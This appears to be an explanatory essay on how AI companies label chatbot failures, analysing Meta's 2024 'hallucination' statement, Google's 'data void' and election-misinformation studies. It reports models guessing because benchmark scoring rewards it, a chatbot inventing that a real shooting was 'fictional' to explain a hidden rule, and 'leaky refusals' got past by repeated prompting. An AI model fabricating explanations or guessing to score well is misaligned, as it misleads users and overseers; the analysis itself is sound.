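# How AI companies name their models' failures, and what the names do to blame and repair

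## How companies explain failures, and where the word "hallucination" came from

When an AI product's failure draws public criticism, the company behind it usually explains the failure in a blog post, a reply on social media or a spokesperson's comment to a reporter. Most of these crisis statements give the failure a short name. Since 2024, Meta has spoken of "hallucinations", Google of a "data void", xAI of an "unauthorized modification", Amazon of "user error" and Anthropic of "unintended" actions.

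After a failure, the public judges how far the company caused it and could have prevented it, which researchers call the attribution of responsibility. The name given to the cause can shift that judgement, and it also suggests what to repair. An engineer who is told that the web lacks good pages on a subject will do different work from one who is told that a colleague changed a setting without permission. Whether the name is accurate depends on what happened inside the product.

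### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, in a loop that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who later helped to found OpenAI, described in a 2015 blog post about an earlier, much smaller kind of model. The program takes in some text, assigns a probability to every possible next character, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Today's chatbots mostly work with words and fragments of words instead of single characters, but the loop is the same, and no step in it looks up a fact. A setting called temperature controls how far the program strays from the most likely choice, and a higher setting gives more variety and more mistakes.

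The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a large body of text that ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions, avoid certain content and make fewer false statements.

Both stages leave errors behind, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so if a date turns up only once in the training text, the model has little to separate it from the 364 wrong ones. By their analysis, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. More generally, they show that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly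 twice its error rate when it only sorts valid statements from invalid ones. Writing is harder because every sentence involves an implicit choice among many candidates.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say it does not know instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models discourages this. Most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests therefore gets a model that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

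Many products add retrieval, which means they look up documents, usually by web search, and give them to the model before it answers. The company decides when the search runs and which sources it covers. The company also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, on matters such as tone, forbidden subjects and which sources to trust. An employee can edit the system prompt without retraining the model. Refusal rules make the system decline to answer on a given subject. A company can train a refusal rule into the model, write it into the system prompt, or enforce it with a filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks those that break the rule. Policy choices are decisions like these about what the system may say, do or be used for.

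Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polling stations in her county close at 6 p.m., when they close at 8. The model may never have learned the county's hours and made up a plausible time, which is a fabrication. Or the county may have extended its hours last spring, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model gave the old ones, which is stale knowledge. The product may not have run a search, or may have found an old page, which is a retrieval gap. Or someone at the company may have typed the wrong hours into the system prompt. Any of these errors may also involve a policy choice, since the company could have sent every question about voting to the county's election office and decided against it.

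Each cause needs a different repair. Rewarding the model more for abstaining would help with the fabrication but not with a bad search result. A fresher search index would fix the old page but not the faulty system prompt. Yet the voter sees the same sentence whatever the cause. A single word for all of these failures is a catch-all label, and the industry's most common one is "hallucination".

### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

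Computer scientists were using the word "hallucination" decades before companies sold chatbots. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, examined the early papers and found that the term developed separately in text processing and image processing.

The use of "hallucination" for errors in processing text starts in 1982, with a technical report by John Irving Tait on automatic summarising. A program called FRUMP looked for familiar kinds of story in a text and sometimes found one that was not there, which Tait called the "hallucination of matches". He complained that the program gave no sign of difficulty, and thought it would probably be better if it produced no analysis in such cases. OpenAI's researchers also asked for abstention in 2025.

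In image research, "hallucination" described something the engineers wanted. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis proposed a network for cleaning up fingerprints and used "hallucination" for its first stage, which produced fingerprint-like patterns from random input. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) enlarged 12-by-16-pixel pictures of faces eightfold in each direction. For each spot in the picture, their program found the training face that looked most similar at low resolution and copied its fine detail. This added eyebrows and lips for which the input held almost no evidence. Baker and Kanade described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated" and treated this as an advantage of the method. It beat a standard way of enlarging images by a wide margin on faces, but did worse than the standard way on miscellaneous pictures without faces. They also remarked that the process adds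 no new information, though a person who saw the enlarged face would feel much more confident about whether they had seen it before.

Karpathy used the verb with some amusement in 2015, when a model he had trained on Wikipedia wrote a Yahoo web address that did not exist. He wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a review of how researchers define the term, traces its unfavourable sense in language research to 2017 descriptions of translation software whose output was fluent but unrelated to the input. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) gave the name to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and warned that they damage users' trust. A hallucination was now a fault, and comparing the translation with the original sentence was a clear test for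 it.

Research on automatic summaries kept that test and made it more exact. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google, classed a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresented what the document said, while extrinsic ones added information that was not in it. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong, but the rest were true. One model, for example, correctly wrote that a London mayoral election was the 2016 election, though the article had not said so. As late as 2020, then, a hallucination could be a true statement, and Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they improved the summary.

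A chatbot often has no source document to compare with. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021)

A study of conversational systems used "knowledge hallucination" for factually inaccurate statements, and found that retrieval from Wikipedia reduced them significantly. This definition compared statements with the world, whereas the older one compared them with a source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still gave "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the most inclusive and standard definition. It justified borrowing the term from psychology on the grounds that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text similarly reads as though it had a real basis.

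After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, use of the word "hallucination" spread beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for the years 2013 to 2023 and collected 333 definitions. Hardly any of the definitions from before ChatGPT came from outside computer science. The definitions varied, and some contradicted each other. Dictionary makers chose "hallucinate" as a word of the year for 2023, and by then the heads of large technology companies were using the noun in press interviews about how they planned to prevent the problem. By 2025, OpenAI research used a very short definition, with Kalai and colleagues calling hallucinations "plausible falsehoods".

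That definition covers the voter's 6 p.m. closing time whichever of the causes produced it, because it describes only the output. Researchers face the same difficulty in their own tests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a mismatch with the answer key does not by itself establish a hallucination or identify its cause, since the key may lack a valid alternative. Critics also object to the word itself. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), for example, argues that speakers can benefit from its everyday sense and then retreat to the technical one.

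### Coombs: the type of crisis and the blame

Public relations researchers have studied which explanations of a failure protect a company's reputation. The best-tested account is situational crisis communication theory, which Timothy Coombs began to develop in 1995. It rests on a finding from psychology that people look for the cause of a sudden, bad event and attribute it either to the situation or to whoever was acting. If they attribute it to the company, they get angry, think worse of the company, buy less from it and complain about it to others.

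Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay asked people to rate how much they blamed the organisation for different kinds of crisis. The ratings fell into three clusters. The Institute for Public Relations' *Crisis Management and Communications White Paper* lists the clusters and the response the theory recommends for each.

| Cluster | Kinds of crisis | Blame | Response with a clean record | Response after similar crises, or with a bad reputation |
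|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumour, workplace violence, tampering by an outsider | Minimal | Safety information and sympathy | Add an excuse or a justification |
| Accidental | Accident or faulty product through technical error; a public challenge to the company's conduct | Low | Add an excuse or a justification | Add compensation or an apology |
| Preventable | Accident or faulty product through human error; misconduct by management | Strong | Add compensation or an apology | Add compensation or an apology |

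Under the theory, a company always gives safety information and expresses sympathy first, then chooses from four families of response. Denial, which the theory reserves for rumours and challenges, means saying there is no crisis, attacking the accuser or finding a scapegoat. Diminishing means offering an excuse (nobody meant it, or nobody could have controlled it) or a justification (the damage is small). Rebuilding means compensating or apologising. Bolstering means reminding people of past good works or praising them for their patience, and is used only to supplement the other three.

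For AI companies, the important distinction in the table is between technical error and human error. If equipment or technology fails, the crisis counts as an accident and an excuse is enough. If a person made the mistake, the crisis counts as preventable and the company owes an apology or money. In the polling hours example, "The model hallucinated" describes a technical error, while "An employee entered the wrong hours in the system prompt" describes a human one. "We knew that it got closing times wrong and released it before the election anyway" describes misconduct, and "an intruder altered our instructions" would make the company a victim. All four explanations might follow the same false sentence, so the name given to the cause can change which row of the table the crisis belongs in.

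Choosing a row too low in the table can also do harm. Coombs (2013) warns in *How Theory Informs Practice* that an apology can increase the damage in a minor crisis because it is overkill. A company that describes an error as technical may therefore be following sound professional advice, and it may also be right about the cause.

The distinction is harder to apply to software than to a burst pipe. A language model's guess is a technical failure, but if Kalai and colleagues are right, it also results partly from how people chose to score models. One could accurately place the same fabrication in either cluster. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that cause and control are harder to identify when an AI system fails.

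A history of similar crises increases the blame a company gets for a new one, which Coombs calls the "Velcro effect", while a good reputation gives little protection. In the table, the recommended response to a second technical error is the same as for a first human error. On this theory, a company that has already explained one failure as a hallucination should get less relief from the word the next time. A company is in the best position if it was the first to report the problem, and in the worst if it knew about the problem and delayed.

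### Benoit: five ways to answer an accusation

Coombs built his list of responses partly on the work of William Benoit, whose image repair theory is a catalogue of the moves open to anyone under accusation. As William Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, explains, an accusation damages a reputation only if the audience believes two things: that the accused is responsible, and that the act was offensive. Denial and evasion go after the first belief. Most of the other moves work on the second. An invented company whose chatbot gave out the wrong polling hours could answer in any of these ways:

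- Denial: "Our chatbot never gave that answer. The screenshot is a fake." Benoit also counts shifting the blame as denial: "The county's website had the wrong time."
- Evading responsibility: "The county changed its hours after our training data ended, and nobody told us." This pleads a lack of information. The company could also plead accident ("the model hallucinated"), good intentions ("we wanted to help people vote") or provocation ("the user was trying to trick it").
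- Reducing offensiveness: "Eleven people saw the answer, all of them before noon." Here the company plays down the harm. It could instead praise its own record, compare the error with something worse, appeal to a larger good, attack its critics or offer compensation.
- Corrective action: "The chatbot now sends every question about voting to the county's election office."
- Admitting fault, which Benoit calls mortification: "We released this without checking it against the counties' own lists. That was our mistake, and we apologise."

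Real statements combine several of these. After its long-distance telephone service in New York broke down, AT&T first tried to shift the blame, then apologised and promised to spend billions on reliability. Benoit thinks the change probably helped. He is more sceptical of Exxon, which blamed the captain of the *Exxon Valdez* for the 1989 oil spill in Alaska. Exxon had hired the captain and given him the ship, so even if he was at fault, the company shared the responsibility. The same reasoning applies to a company that blames a model it trained and released.

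Benoit advises a company at fault to admit it immediately and report its plans to correct the problem. He bases this advice on case studies, but one experiment had a different result. *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five groups of moves within a single crisis over a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness left the company with a better reputation than any of the other four, including corrective action and admission. One experiment with one scenario can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the statement that serves a company best may not be the one that tells the public what will change.

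### Three questions for a crisis statement

Neither theory was designed to test whether an explanation is true. Benoit writes that in these matters "perceptions are more important than reality", and Coombs's experiments measure blame, anger and reputation. Both advise against false denials, but a company that named the wrong cause and was believed would still score well on their measures. Judging whether a name fits the facts requires further questions.

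The name a company gives a failure implies a cause and a repair. "Hallucination" attributes the failure to the model, "user error" to the customer, and "unauthorized modification" to an employee who acted alone. If the model generated false polling hours, the natural remedy is a better model at some later date and, until then, a warning to check important answers. If an employee typed them into the system prompt, the remedy is to have a second person review changes to the prompt, which the company could arrange by the end of the week.

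An outsider can test whether the name is wrong by asking the chatbot the same question several times. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, a chatbot gave three different dates, as we would expect if it were guessing. If the chatbot gives 6 p.m. every time, an old web page or a faulty instruction becomes more likely. The test is weak, though, because models also repeat some errors consistently, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes. The search logs, the edit history of the system prompt and the date on which the training data ended are better evidence. The company holds nearly all of it, and outsiders can check the name only as far as the company publishes those records.

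## Meta's chatbot and the attempt on Donald Trump's life, July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, who was running for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Meta programmed its chatbot, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the attack. Meta AI was available in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and by 28 July some users were posting its answers on X.

Cercone and Swann (2024), reporters at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe two of the screenshots. In one, a user asked about the assassination attempt, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't help and did not always have the latest information. The user then asked about Kamala Harris's campaign against Trump and got a detailed answer that covered her 21 July announcement, eight days after the shooting. In the other, a user asked why the chatbot had so much on Harris and so little on the assassination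 attempt, and it answered that the attempt was "a fictional event".

Some of Trump's supporters accused Meta of hiding the story to help Harris. They also complained about a fact-check label Meta had put on a genuine photograph of Trump with his fist raised, and about Google's search box, which did not suggest the assassination attempt to people who began typing about it. On 30 July Trump urged his followers to "go after Meta and Google", and Meta published its explanation the same day. By then the chatbot had changed. Three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions on 29 and 30 July and all got a summary of the attack, though the chatbot wrongly told one of them that Harris had not announced a presidential run that year.

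### Kaplan's statement, sentence by sentence

Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, a post on its website. The table lists the moves in his explanation in the order he made them and classifies each one using Benoit's catalogue and Coombs's families of response.

| What Kaplan wrote | Benoit | Coombs |
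|---|---|---|
| Meta's systems "were working to protect the importance and gravity of this event" | Evading responsibility: good intentions | Diminishing: excuse |
| Neither problem "was the result of bias" | Denial | Denial |
| Meta understands why people got that impression | No equivalent | Sympathy |
| It is "a known issue" that chatbots are unreliable on breaking news | Evading responsibility: lack of information | Diminishing: excuse |
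| They answer from training data, which can predate the event | Evading responsibility: lack of information | Diminishing: excuse |
| Early reports are full of confusion and conspiracy theories | Evading responsibility: lack of information | Diminishing: excuse |
| To avoid wrong answers, "we programmed it to simply not answer questions about it" | Reducing offensiveness: comparison with something worse | Diminishing: justification |
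| Meta has updated the answers, "but we should have done this sooner" | Corrective action, then admitting fault | Close to rebuilding, but with no apology |
| The chatbot still denied the event "in a small number of cases" | Reducing offensiveness: playing down the harm | Diminishing: justification |
| Such answers are "hallucinations", "an industry-wide issue" | Evading responsibility: accident | Diminishing: excuse |
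| Meta will keep improving these features | Corrective action, with no details | No equivalent |

Five of the eleven moves are excuses, but Kaplan also admitted that people at Meta had decided on the refusal rule and left it in place too long. In Coombs's terms that is human error, which calls for an apology or compensation. Kaplan presented the denials as a technical error, for which an excuse is enough. Apart from the missing apology, his statement roughly follows Coombs's advice. The phrase "a known issue" is riskier, because with it Kaplan conceded that Meta had known about the weakness beforehand.

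Two of the excuses are hard to reconcile. If the model's training data ended before 13 July, it contained no conspiracy theories about the shooting that day. False stories could reach the chatbot only by some later route, such as a web search. Kaplan's worry about confused early reports therefore makes most sense if Meta AI could search the web, but he did not mention searching.

He was much more specific about the photograph. Fact-checkers had correctly labelled a doctored version in which the Secret Service agents appeared to smile. Meta's software looks for copies of labelled pictures, and it matched the real photograph because the two were nearly identical. An engineer could tell from that account which part to adjust. In the sentence about hallucinations, he only named the denials and said that other companies have the problem too.

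### Did the word hide anything?

The text of Meta's statement does not suggest that the company was hiding a decision behind a technical word, though someone who knew only that Meta blamed a hallucination might suspect this. Kaplan disclosed the refusal rule before he used the word, connected the rule to the complaints about refusals, and said Meta should have acted earlier. He applied "hallucinations" only to the false answers that remained. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* reported both explanations, so the disclosure reached at least some of the public.

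Kaplan's disclosure also went against Meta's interest. Users had accused the company of withholding information about the shooting, and he confirmed that it had done so on purpose but denied the motive they suspected. Experts who spoke to Cercone and Swann did not believe that Meta or Google was deliberately favouring a candidate.

The chatbot's refusal message misled people more than Kaplan's statement did. It said the chatbot did not always have up-to-date information, which suggests that it refused because its knowledge was outdated, when Meta had instructed it not to answer. Meta could have written an equally short, honest message saying that Meta AI does not answer questions about this shooting yet and offering some news reports.

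Google had a similar problem that week and described it more plainly, explaining that its autocomplete feature had "built-in protections related to political violence" that were out of date. Both companies had a safety rule, unrelated to a model's guesses, that made some sense on the day of an attack and much less two weeks later.

The statement gives little detail about the denials themselves. Its largest omission is whether the chatbot searched the web before it called the shooting fictional. The chatbot's answer about Harris covered an event later than the shooting, so it had access to newer information, most likely through a search. In that case, the training cutoff alone can't explain why it denied the shooting. But the PolitiFact tester who was told that Harris was not running seems to have received an answer without a search. Perhaps the product searched for only some questions. Settling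 this would require Meta's logs, which Kaplan did not publish.

The order of events is also unclear. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta faces AI accuracy issues as tech industry tackles hallucinations, deepfakes*, the denials began after Meta lifted the refusal rule, but Kaplan wrote that the chatbot "continued" to give wrong answers. Users posted both a refusal and a denial on 28 July, perhaps because the rule worked unevenly or because Meta was still rolling out the change.

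The wording of the exchange about the "fictional event" suggests another possibility, that Meta's refusal rule helped cause the fabrication. The user had asked the chatbot why it had so little to say about the shooting. The true reason was the rule, but a model with no information about the rule could only make up a reason, such as that the event never happened. If so, Kaplan's two categories of failure were less separate than he made them look.

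### One question, four causes

Suppose a user had asked Meta AI in late July 2024, "Was Trump shot at a rally?" The table lists four ways Meta AI could have failed to answer yes.

| Set-up | Likely output | Log or test that identifies it | Repair | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal rule is on | "I can't help with that" | The log shows that a rule or filter applied; the chatbot still answers questions about other events of that month | Lift or narrow the rule, and link to news reports while it lasts | Policy staff, within hours |
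| The rule is off and no search runs | "No", or "I have no record of that" | The log shows no search; the model also misses other events since its cutoff | Make the product search for any question about recent events; train the model to admit that it may be out of date | Engineers who decide when the product searches; the post-training team |
| A search returns pages that deny the event | "No, the shooting was staged", with links | The log holds the false pages; with good pages in their place, the error disappears | Rank reliable sources higher and exclude the false pages | The search team |
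| A search returns correct pages and the model contradicts them | "No", next to a link to a report of the shooting | The log holds the correct pages; the error returns when engineers run the same pages again | Train the model to follow the pages; add a program that compares the answer with them | The post-training team, over weeks or months; product engineers for the added check |

When no search runs, the model has only its training text, which in this case described many Trump rallies and no shooting. "No" is then a likely continuation of the question, and a model whose developers rewarded guessing will tend to give it. Running a search is a more durable repair than training the model on newer text, which would fix this one answer but leave the same problem for the next big event after the new cutoff.

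Using bad pages is a failure of source selection, which Google described in May 2024 when its AI search summaries repeated jokes as facts. A better language model might notice that a page is dubious, but the search team can remove the page without waiting for a better model.

Maynez and colleagues' term "intrinsic hallucination" fits only the answers that contradict correct pages, because only those answers misrepresent a source document. Kaplan's word, "hallucination", fits the denials in the last three rows of the table, so a manager who heard only that word would not know which team to call. Kaplan was right not to apply it to the refusals, because policy staff can fix those without changing the model.

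Users can run some of these tests themselves by asking about something else that happened the same week, as the first user on X did with Harris's campaign, and by opening any links in the answer. But an answer without links doesn't prove that no search ran, and a refusal in general terms looks the same whether it comes from a filter, a system prompt or the model's training.

### How often chatbots get current events wrong

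Meta gave no number for its "small number of cases". The best figures on news come from a later study of other companies' products, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC conducted with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages overall. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

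They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and claims that the cited page did not support. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, a figure that combines outdated facts, invented details and altered quotations. Important context was missing from 14%.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other chatbot exceeded 24%. The broadcasters had begun their questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster in its text without linking to it. The accuracy results are more even, with all four products between 18% and 22%.

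Outdated facts were among the most common errors. Weeks after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. In another answer, Gemini treated Trump's return to the presidency as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot, by contrast, was following its source when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but that source was a BBC article from 2006.

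The chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This supports Kaplan's general claim that chatbots are unreliable on developing news, and shows that other companies' products still had this weakness a year later.

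Refusals had almost disappeared by then. The chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions in the EBU study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that leading chatbots left 31% of its news prompts unanswered in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later. Over the same year, the share of prompts that drew a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Part of that rise came from the chatbots answering more prompts, but the false share of answered prompts also rose, from about 26% to 35%. Meta therefore had a defensible reason for a refusal rule in July 2024. Its mistakes were the misleading message and the lack of an end date.

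Newer studies have focused on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test, which had collected 151,872 answers from seven products by October 2026. Its prompts came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

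A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. A general weakness of the technology can't explain differences that large, so "industry-wide issue" is a poor account of any one company's error rate.

On the eve of the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also asked five chatbots, including Meta AI, whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, in which the supposed voter often claimed to be in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates. The nonprofit's researchers call these "leaky refusals". If a refusal rule is only an instruction to a model, the model may follow it on one attempt and fail to follow it on the next, and Meta's 2024 rule may have failed in the same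 way.

The companies' replies, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) quotes them, do not contain the word "hallucination":

- Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. It also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on requests for voting advice, and that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations in a sample week.
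- OpenAI objected to NPR's own experiment, which it said was designed to draw out a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.
- Microsoft said it had made improvements to how Copilot responds to questions about elections, without saying what they were.
- Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade.

SpaceX, which runs the chatbot Grok, did not reply. Meta's answer is pure bolstering and much less informative than Kaplan's 2024 statement. Anthropic's is the most useful because it gives a cause that others can check. The nonprofit compared Claude's answers through the developer interface with those on the website and found them similar, which counts against Anthropic's explanation, at least for most of the errors.

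### What a web search repairs

By 2026 the leading chatbots could all search the web, the obvious remedy for stale knowledge, but some of their answers were still outdated or wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models with web search switched on. In June 2026 the researchers asked each model 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. Meta's current model, Muse Spark, gave accurate and complete answers 61% of the time and twice gave the date of election day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

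Models do not always search, even when search is switched on. Some answers had no citations, probably because the model had not searched, and only about a third of those answers were complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The questions that models answered without searching may have differed from the rest, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of search exactly. Still, it suggests that a company could prevent many errors by requiring its model to search when asked about voting.

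Other errors persisted even when the models searched the web. For 2026, Arizona law gives voters five calendar days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. In Pennsylvania, all six models said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Outdated pages stay online after a legislature or court changes the rules, and a search can find them as easily as current ones. The researchers advise election officials to take down or archive such pages, which no AI company can do by itself.

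The study also suggests a way to tell bad sources from a bad model without access to logs, by comparing how different chatbots answer the same questions. In Arizona no model got more than 70% of its answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. In Ohio the scores ran from 30% to 83%. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that Arizona lacked current information that was easy to find, so every model did poorly, while in Ohio some models handled complicated rules much better than others. When all the chatbots make the same mistake, the web pages are the first thing to check, but a company whose chatbot is the only one to make it should look at its own product.

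A search can also start from a wrong assumption. In 36 answers, DeepSeek's model wrote as though the current election cycle were 2025. A company can guard against this error by putting the current date in the system prompt. The researchers accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the public versions' instructions, so ordinary users may see the error less often.

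The answer also depends on how the voter phrases the question. Utah asks for four digits of an identification number on mail ballots, but officials can use the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who has never heard of the rule would, only 4 of 36 answers explained it.

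Chatbots do much better with famous falsehoods. The six models rejected 91% of the false or misleading claims that de la Fuente and colleagues put to them in English, and did best on specific stories that journalists had already checked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, similarly found that chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than ordinary search engines. The shooting in Butler was among the most heavily reported events of 2024, so a chatbot that searches for it today should have little trouble. A change to a state's ballot rules gets far less coverage, so a search is more likely to return the old answer.

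## Google's AI Overviews and the "data void", May 2024

Two months before Meta called its chatbot's denials hallucinations, Google had declined to use the word for one of its own failures. In mid-May 2024 it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short summaries, written by a version of its Gemini model, that appear above the usual search results. Within days people were posting screenshots of Overviews that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Google first told the Associated Press that most Overviews were high quality, and that many of the bad examples came from uncommon queries or were doctored. On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published a fuller explanation in a blog post titled *AI Overviews*.

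Reid wrote that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" in the way other products built on language models might. She explained that the model does not answer from its training data alone but works with Google's ranking systems, and that Google designed it to show only information that top web results support. When an Overview is wrong, she wrote, it is usually because the system misread the query or "a nuance of language" on a web page, or because it had few good pages to draw on, which she called a "data void".

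### From the query to the summary

A search product that uses retrieval determines whether to write a summary, then ranks pages by how well they match the query. The model writes its answer from the top-ranked pages, with links. Google would not confirm that Overviews worked this way, but Chirag Shah, a professor who studies online search, told MIT Technology Review for *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* that he thought it highly likely.

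The rock answer began with a query about how many rocks a person should eat each day. In 2021 the satirical newspaper The Onion published an article in which geologists recommended at least one small rock a day. ResFrac, a geological software company, linked to it on its own site under the same headline, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), because the article's photograph showed one of its advisers. Hardly anyone writes seriously about eating rocks, so the joke matched the query better than anything else, and it now also appeared on the website of a company with expertise in geology. Molloy (2024) reported in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion* that the Overview repeated the advice and attributed it to "UC Berkeley geologists".

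Reid was right that this summary was faithful to its source, but it left out the signs that the source was a joke. Google's ordinary results apparently turned up the same satire, according to One Foot Tsunami's blog post *Warning* (2024), but they showed its source more clearly.

The glue answer was a response to a search about cheese that would not stick to pizza. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced it to an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit that suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Plenty of cooking sites explain how to keep cheese on a pizza, so this was not a data void. The system used a bad page when better ones existed. Shah explained that the comment was relevant to the query, and that the writing step does not check whether a relevant page is right. Reddit was not an obscure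 source for Google either. Google pays the site $60 million a year, as 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* pointed out.

Other errors came from misrepresenting reliable sources. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, the Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. Its source, according to The National (2024), was a chapter in an Oxford University Press book titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" The chapter discussed the false theory, but the Overview stated it as fact. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, this would be an intrinsic hallucination because the answer misrepresents its source, while the rock answer would not be a hallucination.

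Another Overview credited President Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, with university degrees earned between 1947 and 2012. The likely source is a humorous list by the Wisconsin Alumni Association of graduates who share their names with presidents. The list was accurate, but the Overview merged several people called Andrew Johnson into one. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts such failures into at least sixteen types and includes a similar case, in which a model combined facts about two unrelated defendants.

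One answer does look made up. An Associated Press reporter asked whether cats had been on the moon, and the Overview's answer was that astronauts had met and played with cats there, and that Neil Armstrong's "small step" was a cat's. The agency named no page that contained this. The system may have drawn on a joke here too, but if it didn't, the answer was a fabrication, which Reid's "generally" allows for.

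### The repairs Google announced

Reid's post listed several repairs. The table matches them to the errors.

| What went wrong | Example | Cause Reid named | Repair she announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found no serious page | Eating rocks | Nonsensical query; data void; satire | Detect nonsensical queries and show no Overview; limit satire |
| The search used an unreliable page when better ones existed | Glue on pizza | "Sarcastic or troll-y" forum posts | Limit user-written content where it could give misleading advice |
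| The model misread a good page | Obama's religion | Misinterpreted language on the page | Unspecified changes to algorithms, or removal of the answer |
| The system merged people with the same name | Andrew Johnson's degrees | None specific to this | None specific to this |

She also announced that Google would show fewer Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, and had tightened the rules for health.

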